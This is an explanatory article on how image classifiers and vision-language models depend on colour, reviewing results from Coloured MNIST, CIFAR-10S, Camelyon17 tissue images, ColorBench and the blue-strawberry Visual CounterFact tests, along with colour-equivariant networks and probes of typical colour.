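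In some cases, colour is useful but not fully reliable. Lengyel and colleagues point out that monkshood's purple-blue colour clearly separates it from snapdragons, but that flowers of the same class also vary in colour. Ignoring colour would therefore discard useful evidence, but a model that relies too heavily on a class's typical colour will miss the unusual flowers.

Even when colour is a legitimate cue, the pixel values a model receives also depend on the light and camera. Suppose an unripe banana has RGB values of (150, 180, 60), a yellowish green. A warm lamp that raises red by 20% and lowers green by 10% changes them to (180, 162, 60), which is yellow. A ripeness model trained in daylight might then classify the banana as ripe.

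### Digits with misleading colours

Arjovsky and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, built a dataset in which colour is certain to mislead. It has become known as Coloured MNIST. The task is to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9), and the researchers prepared the images as follows:

1. They labelled each image "low" or "high" and then switched a quarter of the labels at random. The digit's shape therefore predicts the final label only 75% of the time.
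2. They coloured each digit red or green. In one group of training images, the colour matched the label 80% of the time, and in another group 90%.
3. In the test images, the colour matched the label only 10% of the time.

The first two rows of the table give the accuracy of simple rules, calculated from this design. The other rows give averages over ten training runs.

| Rule or network | Training groups | Test images |
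|---|---|---|
| Follow the colour | 85% | 10% |
| Follow the digit | 75% | 75% |
| Ordinary network | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Ordinary network, grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |

The ordinary network did far worse than chance on the test images. Following colour helped during training, because colour was right about 65% of the time when colour and digit disagreed. The network's training accuracy of 87.4% is higher than the 85% that the best rule based on digit and colour could average, so it had probably also memorised some training images.

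The network trained on grey images came within two points of the 75% ceiling, although it did worse than the ordinary network on the training groups. Anyone choosing between the two by standard accuracy would have picked the ordinary network, which did worse under the test conditions.

Invariant risk minimisation, the method Arjovsky and colleagues were testing, tries to drop unreliable cues without being told which they are. It looks for features that work best with the same final classifier in every training group. Colour fails this test because the odds that it is right are 4 to 1 in the first group and 9 to 1 in the second, so no single level of confidence suits both. The odds for the digit are 3 to 1 in both groups, so the same classifier suits each. The method therefore needs training groups that differ in how strongly colour is linked to the label.

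This method has not always worked. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) applied it to another coloured version of MNIST, with two colours per label, and tried two ways of dividing the training images into groups. With either grouping, the method did no better than ordinary training, whereas the greyscale baseline "worked perfectly".

Removing colour fixes the problem in Coloured MNIST only because its designers made colour the unreliable cue. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) includes versions of the dataset in which colour, rather than the digit, keeps a stable link with the label. Converting these images to grey removes the only reliable cue. The failures of invariant risk minimisation were also more evident in these versions.

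### Photographs that are grey in some classes

Wang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition*, linked labels to the presence of colour instead of to particular hues. They made CIFAR-10S from CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class. They turned 5% of the training images grey in five classes and 95% in the other five, so half of all the training images were grey. They then tested networks on two copies of the usual test set, one entirely in colour and one entirely in grey.

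A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10S scored 89.0% on the colour copy, while one trained only on grey images scored 93.0%. The images in CIFAR-10S contained more information, but the link between colour and class raised the error rate from 7% to 11%. The mistakes of the network trained on CIFAR-10S fit this explanation, because it assigned too many colour images to the five classes that had mostly been in colour during training.

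Wang and colleagues' test sets remove the link, so these figures are accuracies after the shift. A random split of CIFAR-10S would have kept the link in the test images and probably given the first network a higher score.

The researchers also compared several repairs. The table gives the average accuracy on the colour and grey copies.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.5% |
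| Repeating the rare kinds of image more often | 89.1% |
| Penalising features that reveal whether an image is grey | about 84% |
| Separate outputs for colour and grey images, added together | 92.0% |

Trying to stop the network from distinguishing colour images from grey ones made it worse at recognising objects. Wang and colleagues found a likely reason in a network trained only on colour images. A simple classifier using that network's internal features identified whether a new image was grey with 82% accuracy, so features that help to recognise objects seem to carry this information anyway.

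The best method uses a mostly shared network with two sets of outputs, one trained on the colour images and the other on the grey ones. The first set is biased towards the classes that were mostly in colour and the second towards the rest, so adding their scores largely cancels the biases.

Coloured MNIST and CIFAR-10S show that ordinary training can pick up a misleading link between colour and label. They cannot show how common such links are in ordinary benchmarks, because the researchers chose the strength of the link and how it changed. If the colours in the Coloured MNIST test images had been random, the colour rule would have scored 50% instead of 10%. Colour also predicted the training labels better than digit shape only because the researchers had switched some labels, which left shape correct about 75% of the time. In many photographic benchmarks, shape and texture predict the label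 much more reliably than that.

### Unfamiliar colours

A network can also fail on new colours when colour never predicted the label in training. Elavarthi, Lee and Ralescu (2023), in *On the Ability of CNNs to Extract Color-Invariant Intensity-Based Features*, trained a small network on MNIST digits that were all green, so a colour-only baseline would be at chance on these images.

The network recognised 99% of green test digits. Accuracy fell to 40% when each test digit was randomly coloured red, green or blue. The green digits, a third of the total, account for 33 of those 40 percentage points, so the network can have recognised only about 10% of the red and blue digits, which is what guessing would achieve. It recognised 21% of digits that had a red, a green and a blue stripe.

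The likely cause is that the red and blue channels were empty during training, so the network never learned to use them. A network trained on digits in each of the three colours scored 98% or 99% on single-coloured digits and 97% on striped ones. The failure came from too little variety in the training colours, not from a shortcut.

Standard accuracy overstated generalisation here as badly as in many cases with a shortcut. A low colour-only baseline therefore does not guarantee that a model will generalise to new colours. However, an all-green dataset is an extreme case, and few photographic benchmarks are nearly as uniform.

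### Ordinary photographs with colour labels

To avoid unnatural test images, researchers can sort ordinary photographs by colour and compare accuracy between the groups. *ColorSense* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) collected 110,000 colour labels for this purpose. People recorded the main colour of the object and of the background in all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, and of the object alone in 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. They chose from red, green, blue, grey, brown, black, white and "others".

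Chiu and colleagues then divided the ImageNet images into three groups. In "hard" images, the object and background are the same colour. In "easy" images, their colours contrast strongly, and the rest are "medium". Every family of networks was most accurate on the easy images and least accurate on the hard ones. The table shows the average accuracy gap between the best and worst groups, in percentage points.

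| Networks | All of ImageNet | Land vehicles only |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| ResNet | 3.1 | 6.6 |
| ResNeXt | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| ConvNeXt | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Swin Transformer V2 | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 2.5 | 6.9 |

Larger networks did not have clearly smaller gaps, and longer training with more varied images reduced the gap by only about 0.6 points on average. Networks trained without labels showed the same pattern.

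These gaps compare images by the contrast between object and background, so they don't measure how much networks depend on an object's typical colour. A polar bear on snow belongs in the hard group although its colour is normal, and a blue strawberry on a white plate could be easy. The contrast score that Chiu and colleagues used comes from guidelines for readable web pages and compares luminance, so part of the gap may have little to do with chroma. Hard images may also show different classes or smaller objects than easy ones, which could account for some of the gap.

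A more direct test could use the colour labels to compare a network's accuracy on the usual and unusual colours within each class. If the network recognised 90% of yellow school buses but only 50% of white ones, colour would be a plausible reason.

*ImageNet-X* (Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) came closer to that comparison. For each ImageNet validation image, a trained annotator saw three typical images of the same class and marked how the validation image differed from them, choosing from sixteen possible differences that included colour, pose, texture, background and something blocking the view. The typical images were the ones a ResNet-50 had classified correctly with the most confidence.

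The researchers kept the most important difference for each image and calculated an error ratio:

error ratio = (1 − accuracy on images with that difference) / (1 − overall accuracy)

If a network classifies 80% of all images correctly but only 70% of those that differ mainly in colour, the ratio of error rates is 30 / 20 = 1.5. A ratio of 1 means that the network makes mistakes no more often on those images than on all images.

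Across 2,200 models, mistakes were most associated with differences in texture, unusual subcategories (such as a rare breed) and partly hidden objects. Models handled differences in colour, pose and background comparatively well. This pattern held across different network designs and types of training.

An image can differ in colour from three typical images and still have a common colour for its class. If the three typical images happened to show red cars, for example, a blue car would count as different. Still, if networks depended heavily on typical colours throughout ImageNet, colour should have come out worse in this comparison.

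Both datasets use ImageNet's own validation images, so they show how accuracy varies with colour within the benchmark. Testing accuracy when the link between colour and label changes requires images from another source.

### Tissue images from new hospitals

Camelyon17, a collection of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, provides such images. Many researchers use the version in *WILDS* (2020), a set of benchmarks for real distribution shifts. This version has 455,954 small squares cut from 50 microscope slides, and the task is to decide whether the centre of a square contains tumour. Three hospitals supply the training images, a fourth the validation images and the fifth the test images.

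The hospitals' images differ in colour. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) describes tissue from one hospital as "markedly more purple" than matching tissue from another. Colour also correlates with the label within the training hospitals. According to *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (2023), a model trained on their images can learn to separate tumour from normal tissue with a simple threshold on average colour.

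Standard accuracy is a poor guide to performance in hospitals the model wasn't trained on. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports a network that was right on 96.6% of new images from the training hospitals, but on only 78.7% and 67.3% of images from two unseen hospitals. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) found that models with 95% accuracy in the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% in an unseen one.

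These losses need not all come from colour. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* notes that the mix of cancer stages varies between hospitals, which changes the shapes of the cells. *WILDS*, however, cites earlier work that found staining to be the main source of variation in similar datasets.

The best evidence that colour is responsible comes from changing it during training. Doerrich, Di Salvo and colleagues (2026), in *Simple, Safe, and Overlooked*, tested a method called Colorist, which gives a training image the overall colours of another image. For each colour channel, it applies

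x′ = (x − μ) × (σₛ / σ) + μₛ

where μ and σ are the average and spread of the original image's values, and μₛ and σₛ are those of the other image. Take a red value of 150 in an image with an average of 140 and a spread of 20. If the other image has an average of 180 and a spread of 10, the new value is 10 × 0.5 + 180 = 185. The tissue keeps its structure, but its stain looks like that of another slide.

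The researchers did this to 30% of the training images, taking the colours from elsewhere in the training set. They compared this method with other ways of varying the images, training the same network design three times for each. The table shows balanced accuracy. The middle column is for networks trained on breast tissue with the usual pink and purple stain and tested on bowel tissue with a different kind of stain. The last column is an average over twelve medical collections with ordinary test sets.

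| Training | Camelyon17, new hospital | New stain and organ | Ordinary test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No changes | 63% | 61% | 79% |
| Random flips | 69% | 49% | 76% |
| Random crops | 70% | 61% | 79% |
| Greyscale | 74% | 64% | 65% |
| Colour jitter | 94% | 71% | 78% |
| Colorist | 93% | 87% | 79% |

Colour jitter raised accuracy on images from the new Camelyon17 hospital by 31 points, while flips raised it by 6 and crops by 7. The general benefit of more varied training images cannot explain so large a difference, so much of the original drop in accuracy must have come from differences in colour, brightness or contrast. Jitter did not improve accuracy on the ordinary test sets, so a researcher who looked only at standard accuracy would have had no reason to use it.

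The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. In the same study, ordinary training with a different software package's settings reached 79% in the new hospital, which would halve jitter's advantage. Doerrich and colleagues describe simple jitter as too limited to cope with severe shifts. This fits the results for the new stain and organ, but on Camelyon17 jitter did slightly better than their own method.

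Neither method worked in every case. On one set of skin photographs, training on light skin and testing on dark skin gave an accuracy of 36% with neither method, 39% with jitter and 40% with Colorist. Guessing among the three classes would give 33%.

The greyscale row supports the idea that colour in tissue images is partly useful and partly misleading. Accuracy rose by 11 points on images from the new hospital but fell by 14 on the ordinary test sets. Doerrich and colleagues do not say whether they also turned the test images grey, so some of that fall may come from training on grey images and testing on colour ones.

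Most research on colour in tissue images cannot answer this question. Haisch and colleagues found that none of the tissue studies in their review tested whether models generalise to other data. The one study of reduced colour trained and tested each model on the same dataset, so its greyscale results might differ at a new hospital.

The problem also affects foundation models, which are large networks trained on many tissue images and used as the basis for other models. *HERO* (2026) warns that if a foundation model stores information about the stain, scanner or hospital, every model built on it inherits this information. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports gains from further training on matched images that differ in how laboratories acquired them.

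### Does less colour reliance mean better generalisation?

Greyscale training had opposite effects on two of Doerrich and colleagues' other tests, which both involved sorting blood cells into 13 types. It raised accuracy from 16% to 41% when the network trained on cells from bone marrow and was tested on cells from blood. When the training and test cells both came from blood but from different laboratories, it lowered accuracy from 31% to 10%, little better than guessing.

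Lengyel and colleagues wanted a network that could handle new colours without discarding colour. They distinguish colour-invariant networks, whose output stays the same when every hue shifts, from colour-equivariant networks, whose internal responses shift predictably with the hues. A colour-equivariant network can therefore recognise a shape in a new colour and still register that colour.

Their network applies every first-layer filter in several versions, each with its weights rotated by a different angle around the colour circle. With three versions, the rotations are 0°, 120° and 240°. A rotation of 120° moves the red weights to green, the green to blue and the blue to red. A filter that has learned to detect red curves therefore also has versions that detect green and blue ones. Later layers preserve the information about which version responded.

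To test this, the researchers made a set of coloured digits with 30 classes, one for each combination of ten digits and three colours, so colour was part of the label. The training set had only 1,514 images, and some classes were much rarer than others. On a balanced test set, an ordinary network averaged 71.6% and the equivariant network averaged 91.4%, with the largest gains on the rare classes. The equivariant network could use what it had learned about a common red 7 to help recognise a rare blue one. A network given only grey images scored 24.2%, because it could not tell the three colours apart.

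*A Hypertoroidal Covering for Perfect Color Equivariance* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to saturation and luminance. These are harder to treat than hue because they have a minimum and a maximum, whereas hues form a circle. Earlier networks cut off values that were shifted past the maximum, which lost information. Yang and colleagues instead map each value onto a circle with a sine function, so that a shift past the maximum turns back towards the minimum.

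On computer-generated pictures of simple objects, an ordinary network made no errors with the original colours but got 51% wrong after a shift in hue. The hue-equivariant version with four rotations made no errors in either case. The Camelyon17 results in the table are more informative. They show accuracy, calculated from the published error rates, for networks of about the same size.

| Network | Accuracy on Camelyon17 |
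|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 71.1% |
| Lengyel and colleagues' hue-equivariant design | 71.2% |
| Yang and colleagues, hue | 72.5% |
| Yang and colleagues, luminance | 78.1% |
| Yang and colleagues, saturation | 87.9% |
| Yang and colleagues, hue and saturation | 79.1% |
| Yang and colleagues, all three | 80.0% |

Treating hues alike made almost no difference, but treating levels of saturation alike removed more than half of the errors. Yang and colleagues attribute this to uneven saturation in the dataset. A hue rotation would therefore have been a poor test of whether these networks would generalise to images from a new hospital, although it measures colour reliance.

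Adding hue to saturation made the results worse. All the networks had the same number of parameters, so those with more colour versions of each filter had fewer different filters. The researchers also warn that equivariance can reduce accuracy when colours hardly change between training and use.

Changing how a network treats colour can also affect its other weaknesses. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found that colour jitter made networks better at handling differences in colour and brightness but worse with unusual poses.

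One might still hope that networks with less colour reliance generalise better on average. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, tested this kind of claim for other properties. They compared 48 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their training, and measured three things:

- whether each network preferred shape or texture when the two conflicted
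- how well it recognised images that contained only coarse or only fine detail
- which sizes of detail it needed, judged by adding noise to grey, low-contrast images

No single measured property explained the networks' accuracy on all four kinds of image: ordinary ImageNet images, damaged images, drawings and other artistic versions, and images altered to fool the network. Networks that relied more on shape, as people do, were less accurate on ordinary images.

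The study gives reason to doubt that any one property of the kind it measured will predict performance under every distribution shift. It is not evidence that colour is unimportant for generalisation, because it did not measure reliance on colour. Its noise test could not have detected that reliance either, since it used grey images.

Gavrikov and Keuper also found that accuracy on ImageNet's validation images had a rank correlation of 0.79 with average accuracy on most of the other benchmarks. Standard accuracy can thus be a fair guide to which ImageNet network will do better elsewhere, even if all of them lose accuracy there. On Camelyon17, standard accuracy is not a fair guide even to which network will do better. Measuring the relative accuracy of Gavrikov and Keuper's 48 networks on grey images would show whether colour reliance helps predict their accuracy elsewhere, beyond what standard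 accuracy already predicts.

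## Do benchmarks for vision-language models have the same problem?

A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and answers in words. Most combine an image encoder, which turns the picture into lists of numbers, with a language model trained on large amounts of text. That text mentions the colours of many things, so the model may answer that a banana is yellow without using the picture.

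The role of colour depends on the question. For "Which fruit is this?", colour is a cue to the answer, as it was for the networks in earlier sections. For "What colour is this fruit?", colour is the answer. For "How many fruits are there?", colour should not affect the answer.

When a question asks for an object's colour, a model can take a shortcut by answering with the object's typical colour. Suppose a benchmark asks for the colour of the banana in 100 photographs, 90 of yellow bananas and 10 of green ones. A model that always answers "yellow" scores 90% without using the image. Another model uses the image but makes some mistakes, and scores 88%. If we recolour every banana blue, the first model drops to 0% and the second should stay near 88%.

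Wrongly coloured images give clearer results for colour questions than for object recognition. A network may fail to identify a blue strawberry because the image is too different from those it was trained on. But if a model identifies the strawberry and answers that it is red, the answer comes from prior knowledge instead of the image. Results on grey images are harder to interpret, because "yellow" and "grey" are both reasonable answers when the question is about the colour of a banana.

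### Eleven tasks about colour

*COLORBENCH* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 vision-language models on 11 tasks that involve colour, using 5,814 multiple-choice questions with three to six options each. Ten of the tasks test whether models can name, compare or reason about colours, and the eleventh tests whether their answers stay the same when the colours change.

The researchers also turned the images for the first ten tasks grey and asked the same questions. For each model and task, they calculated

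(accuracy in colour − accuracy in grey) / accuracy in colour

which is 1 minus the uncorrected relative accuracy, so it is negative if a model does better in grey.

The table lists the ten tasks with the accuracy of people and of OpenAI's o3, the strongest model tested. The last column describes how greyscale images affected most of the 32 models.

| Task | o3 | People | Accuracy in grey |
|---|---|---|---|
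| Name an object's colour | 84.2% | 92.0% | Fell |
| Give the numerical code of a colour | 57.2% | – | Fell |
| Find the object of a given colour | 92.2% | 90.1% | Fell |
| Estimate how much of the image a colour covers | 71.6% | 59.6% | Fell |
| Compare colours | 82.2% | 79.8% | Fell |
| Count the objects of a given colour | 45.6% | 81.3% | Fell |
| Count the colours | 46.1% | 62.0% | Fell for about half, rose for about half |
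| Read a number or text made of coloured dots | 63.1% | 94.0% | Fell for about half, rose for about half |
| Judge colours in an optical illusion | 58.1% | 63.0% | Rose |
| Find or count camouflaged things | 80.0% | 83.8% | Rose |

Only three people took part, with 50 questions per task, so the human figures are rough. Even so, the gaps of more than 30 points on coloured dots and on counting objects are too large to dismiss.

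On the first six tasks, accuracy should fall when the images are grey, because the questions are about colours that are no longer there. A model that kept its full accuracy would have to be getting its answers from something other than colour.

Liang and colleagues suggest that colour may matter less for counting colours and reading dots, because some models can reach the answer without it. But many models may have been guessing even when the images were in colour. Most of the open models scored below 30% on reading dots, and nearly all models scored below 35% on counting colours. Guessing would score between 17% and 33%, depending on the number of options. If a model is guessing on the colour images, turning them grey will raise its score about as often as it lowers it.

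The researchers attribute the gains on illusions and camouflage to the removal of misleading colour. An animal that is the same colour as its background may be easier to find by its texture in greyscale. For illusions, however, greyscale conversion can also change the problem. If coloured surroundings make two identical greys look tinted, removing the colour removes the illusion, so a model can answer correctly without having learned to resist it.

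### A strict score for robustness

The eleventh task uses questions whose answers do not depend on colour. Liang and colleagues took 493 images with such questions from an existing benchmark and made nine recoloured versions of each. They shifted the hue by 90°, 180° or 270° in the whole image, in the object the question is about, or in the largest region unrelated to the question. People then removed versions in which the change looked unnatural or was too small to notice.

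The robustness score is the share of images for which the model answers correctly on both the original and every recoloured version.

This score can differ greatly from average accuracy. Suppose a test has ten questions, each with an original image and nine recoloured versions. Model A answers seven questions correctly on every version and the other three wrongly on every version, so its average accuracy and strict score are both 70%. Model B gets one version of each question wrong, so its average accuracy is 90% but its strict score is 0%.

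Model B is more accurate than Model A, but its answers change when the colours do, while colour has no effect on A's answers. Average accuracy ranks B first and the strict score ranks A first, so a researcher needs both measures.

The results on ColorBench varied widely:

| Model | Strict robustness |
|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-78B | 86.2% |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 70.7% |
| Gemini 2 Flash, reasoning step by step | 73.6% |
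| GPT-4o | 46.2% |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 69.9% |
| LLaVA-OV-0.5B | 38.7% |

GPT-4o answered every version correctly for 46.2% of the questions. Its average accuracy across all the images could be anywhere from about 46%, if it got every version of the other questions wrong, to about 95%, if it made only one mistake on each of them.

The strict score also doesn't prove that colour caused the mistakes. A model that gets the original image wrong fails regardless of colour, so the strict score can never exceed accuracy on the originals. Dividing the strict score by that accuracy would give the share of correct answers that survive recolouring. Random mistakes also lower the strict score, since a single mistake in ten images counts as a failure. A model with an independent 5% chance of a mistake on each image gets all ten right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), even if colour has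 no effect on its answers. Asking the same question ten times about the unchanged image would show how much of the loss is random.

GPT-4o gained almost 24 points when told to think step by step. The images were the same, so the limits of its image encoder cannot fully explain its low score without this instruction. Larger models also tended to be more robust, with a rank correlation of 0.74 between size and score.

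### The blue strawberry

ColorBench's recoloured images come with questions whose answers don't depend on colour. *Pixels Versus Priors* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) instead asks questions whose answer is a colour. Its dataset, Visual CounterFact, contains objects with a strong typical colour and shows each one once in that colour and once in a wrong colour. A strawberry, for example, is shown in blue as well as red.

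They built the colour part of the dataset in four steps:

1. They collected objects with a typical colour from surveys of people, and added classes from CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with the help of GPT-4o.
2. They searched for a realistic picture of each object in its typical colour on a white background.
3. They asked a vision-language model, LLaVA-Next, what colour the object was likely to be, and picked the wrong colour from the five common colours it considered least likely. They avoided similar pairs such as red and orange.
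4. They separated the object from its background and changed its hue, while keeping its texture and shading.

This produced 575 pairs of images. The dataset also has images with wrong sizes, such as a fly bigger than a strawberry.

The researchers asked three models two questions about each image. For the blue strawberry, these were "What color is this strawberry?", where the correct answer is "blue", and "What color are most strawberries?", where the correct answer is "red" whatever the picture shows.

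| Model | "This", normal colour | "This", wrong colour | "Most", normal colour | "Most", wrong colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next-7B | 82.1% | 81.7% | 84.2% | 37.9% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.2% | 83.7% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 86.8% | 82.6% | 84.5% | 43.3% |

When the question was about the picture, wrong colours lowered the models' scores by at most 4 points. Most of the remaining mistakes were between similar colours, such as gold and orange. A model that only recalled typical colours would have scored close to zero on the wrongly coloured objects, so these models were evidently using the image.

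The models had the opposite weakness, often reporting the colour they saw even when the question was about strawberries in general. A blue strawberry in the picture then lowered accuracy by about 40 points or more. A person who knows that strawberries are red would probably not change their mind after seeing one picture of a blue one.

The colour is easy to identify in these pictures, however, because each shows one object on a plain background and the whole object has changed colour. A model might rely more on prior knowledge when the object is small, badly lit or only partly coloured.

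The models still had the knowledge they failed to use. Golovanevsky and colleagues recorded a model's internal values for both questions about the same image and averaged the difference over many images. Adding the average difference to those values as the model produced an answer changed 92.5% of colour answers, on average, from the typical colour to the visible one. Subtracting it pushed the model towards its prior knowledge.

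### Why the image usually wins

Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers from the image or from prior knowledge. They tested five models with 3 to 10 billion parameters on 469 of the wrongly coloured images. They asked for either the colour of "this" object "here" or the colour the object "usually" has.

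All five models scored between 86% and 96% when the image showed an object's usual colour, or when the question was about the image. When the question was about the usual colour and the image showed a wrong one, accuracy fell to between 17.7% and 55.7%. Within a model family, the larger model was more accurate. Qwen-VL scored 17.7% with 3 billion parameters and 55.7% with 7 billion, while PaliGemma scored 32.4% with 3 billion and 44.6% with 10 billion. Size is not the only factor, though, since LLaVA-NeXT scored only 21.7% with 7 billion.

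The researchers then examined the models' attention heads, small units that move information from one part of the input to another. They ran a model twice on the same image, once with each question, and copied the output of a single head from one run into the other. If this moved the answer towards the one from the source run, the head helped determine whether the model relied on the image or on its knowledge. Only 2.5% to 4.8% of heads had a strong effect in either direction, and most of those were in the second half of the network.

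Lietzow and colleagues next set the outputs of the heads that promoted the switch to zero. This changed between 68% and 96% of correct answers about the usual colour to the colour in the image, but changed only between 0.8% and 7.5% of correct answers about the image. They conclude that following the image is the default and that using prior knowledge requires these few heads to override that default.

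The size of this asymmetry depends partly on how the researchers found the heads. Both runs used the same image but different questions, which favours heads that respond to the wording. When the researchers instead kept the question fixed and changed the image, removing the heads they found altered between 1.8% and 40.6% of answers about the image. That is still less than the effect on answers about the usual colour, but the top of the range is substantial. They also analysed only images for which a model had answered both questions correctly, which was fewer than a fifth of the images for the smallest Qwen model.

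The same pattern appeared with images that were odd in ways other than colour, such as a snowplough clearing sand. Removing the heads changed 38% to 59% of the answers based on knowledge and 4% to 14% of those based on the image. However, each model had only 17 to 33 usable images, and the difference was not statistically significant for LLaVA-NeXT.

### Drawings with little or no colour

If models follow the image by default, their prior knowledge should matter most when the image gives little evidence of colour. Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When to Call an Apple Red*, using black-and-white line drawings. They filled in between 0% and 100% of each object with small squares of its typical colour or a wrong one. They did the same with plain shapes, such as a pentagon, which have no typical colour. They always asked the models, "What color is the [object] in the image?"

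The study compared GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.5-9B with 173 people. The people chose between white, the colour in question and a third colour that was not in the drawing.

On drawings with no colour, four of the models named a colour in 15% to 25% of cases, for example by calling an uncoloured apple red. Claude Opus 4.6 and the people never did this. No model named a colour for the uncoloured shapes, so the colours must have come from the models' learned associations with the objects.

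When a fifth of the object had its typical colour, all five models called most of the objects coloured, whereas about 70% of people's answers were still "white". Claude Opus 4.6 matched people closely when no more than 10% of the object was coloured, but it too named a colour much more often than people did when 20% to 40% was coloured.

There is no correct answer to whether an apple that is one-fifth red should be called red, so Nemitz and colleagues also asked each model how much of an object must be coloured before the colour applies. GPT-5-mini contradicted its own stated minimum in nearly 60% of cases for objects with a strong typical colour. In one answer, it set the minimum at 50%, noted that the apple was mostly white, and still called it red. People also applied colour names to objects that fell below their stated minimums. The researchers attribute this to people overestimating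 how much of the drawing was coloured, but the models could estimate the share accurately.

These results are consistent with those for the blue strawberry. A fully blue strawberry has a clear colour to report, but an uncoloured drawing does not, and some models then answer with the object's typical colour. An ordinary benchmark would not reveal this, because the typical colour is usually the right answer.

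GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 are much stronger than the models in the strawberry experiments, yet at least one of them still had the problem. Their results also differed, so a result for one strong model can't be assumed to hold for another. Their developers have since released newer models, and the figures may not apply to those.

### Showing the model examples first

When a model gives the wrong colour, it may be unable to detect the colour, or it may detect it but rely on prior knowledge instead. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations by putting solved examples in the prompt before the real question, without further training. If a few examples correct the mistake, the model must already have been able to detect the colour.

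Their colour task uses animals in normal and wrong colours. The examples contained each possible answer about equally often, and mixed normal and wrong colours where possible, so a model could not improve just by copying the most common answer. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for Qwen3-VL models of four sizes when given 16 examples instead of none.

| Parameters | Wrong colours | Normal colours |
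|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | +0.3 | +6.2 |
| 8 billion | +6.7 | +3.3 |
| 32 billion | +15.3 | −3.8 |
| 235 billion | +18.9 | +2.3 |

In the two larger models, nearly all of the gain from the examples came from animals in wrong colours. If the examples had only taught the models how to phrase an answer, the scores in both columns should have risen by similar amounts. Without examples, the largest model must have been wrong on at least 18.9% of the wrongly coloured animals, even though it could identify many of the colours.

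Four other tasks, such as counting the legs of a three-legged peacock, followed the same pattern. Across all five tasks, the largest model gained 27.2 points on images that conflict with prior knowledge and 2.9 on the rest. The smallest models gained little on conflicting images. They did about as well when the researchers shuffled the answers in the examples, which suggests that they hardly used the examples' content.

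The examples may have helped in two ways, though. They showed that the question is about the visible colour, and that wrongly coloured animals are common in this test. Seeing several blue or green animals could make a model rely less on its prior knowledge. Testing with examples that have only normal colours would show how much each of these contributed. Users rarely supply 16 solved examples, so accuracy without them is usually the better estimate of performance in use.

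### A typical colour can survive in a grey image

The uncoloured apple suggests that a model can infer an object's colour from its outline. In *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026) found that even the image encoder contains such information, before any language model is involved. They call an object's typical colour its "canonical colour".

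They collected pictures of 708 kinds of object and labelled each kind with its typical colour, chosen from ten. They turned the pictures grey and evened out the brightness, since a typically white object tends to stay light in a grey picture. They then passed the pictures through an encoder, which they left unchanged, and trained a simple classifier, known as a linear probe, to predict the typical colour from the encoder's internal values.

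The researchers tested the probe on kinds of object that were not in its training data. If bananas were in the test, the probe had to predict yellow from what a grey banana has in common with other yellow things, such as lemons and daffodils. Always choosing white, the most common label, would give an accuracy of 13.98%.

The table shows the best result for four sizes of DINOv2, an encoder that learned from images without captions.

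| Parameters | Colour | Grey | Grey, brightness evened out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 million | 71.1% | 46.2% | 41.8% |
| 86 million | 77.0% | 48.6% | 43.8% |
| 304 million | 79.4% | 51.0% | 46.0% |
| 1.1 billion | 80.6% | 51.8% | 48.0% |

Turning the images grey removed much of the information, but the probe's accuracy was still more than three times the baseline. Evening out the brightness lowered accuracy by another 4 to 5 points, so only a small part of the remaining accuracy came from differences in lightness. Four other encoders also stayed above the baseline. Some of them were trained without captions, so an encoder can learn typical colours from images alone.

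Greyscale conversion might have left a trace of the original hue. To check this, Chen and colleagues turned the wrongly coloured objects from Visual CounterFact grey. A probe could still predict each object's typical colour, but it could not recover the wrong colour the object had before conversion. The information about typical colour must therefore come from what the object is or looks like, not from leftover colour.

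A second probe predicted the object's identity. In the later layers of four of the five encoders, about 55% to 65% of the colour probe's predictions matched the typical colour of the object predicted by the second probe. This partly links the predicted colour to the object's identity, but some of the colour predictions could come from texture or material, because leafy things are often green and metal things are often grey.

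The grayscale test therefore removes colour from an image, but not what a model has learned about the colour of the objects in it. A network that recognises grey lemons may still represent them as yellow. The probe cannot show whether the network uses that information, because a probe can find information that does not affect the network's answers.

Combining an encoder with a language model can also change where in the model information about typical colours is found. In some vision-language models, further training made these colours harder to decode from the encoder alone, but they became decodable again at a later stage of the model.

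### Naming the colour of something else

A model can also use the image but report the colour of the wrong part. In *Color in Visual-Language Models*, Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025) tested this with CLIP, which scores how well a caption fits an image. They made 440,000 pictures, each showing a shape on a plain background, and had CLIP choose a colour to complete "The color of the object is …".

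| Object | Background | CLIP names the object's colour | CLIP names the background's colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured | Coloured | 83.4% | 16.5% |
| Coloured | White, grey or black | 92.9% | 4.6% |
| White, grey or black | White, grey or black | 73.7% | 24.9% |
| White, grey or black | Coloured | 0.2% | 99.8% |

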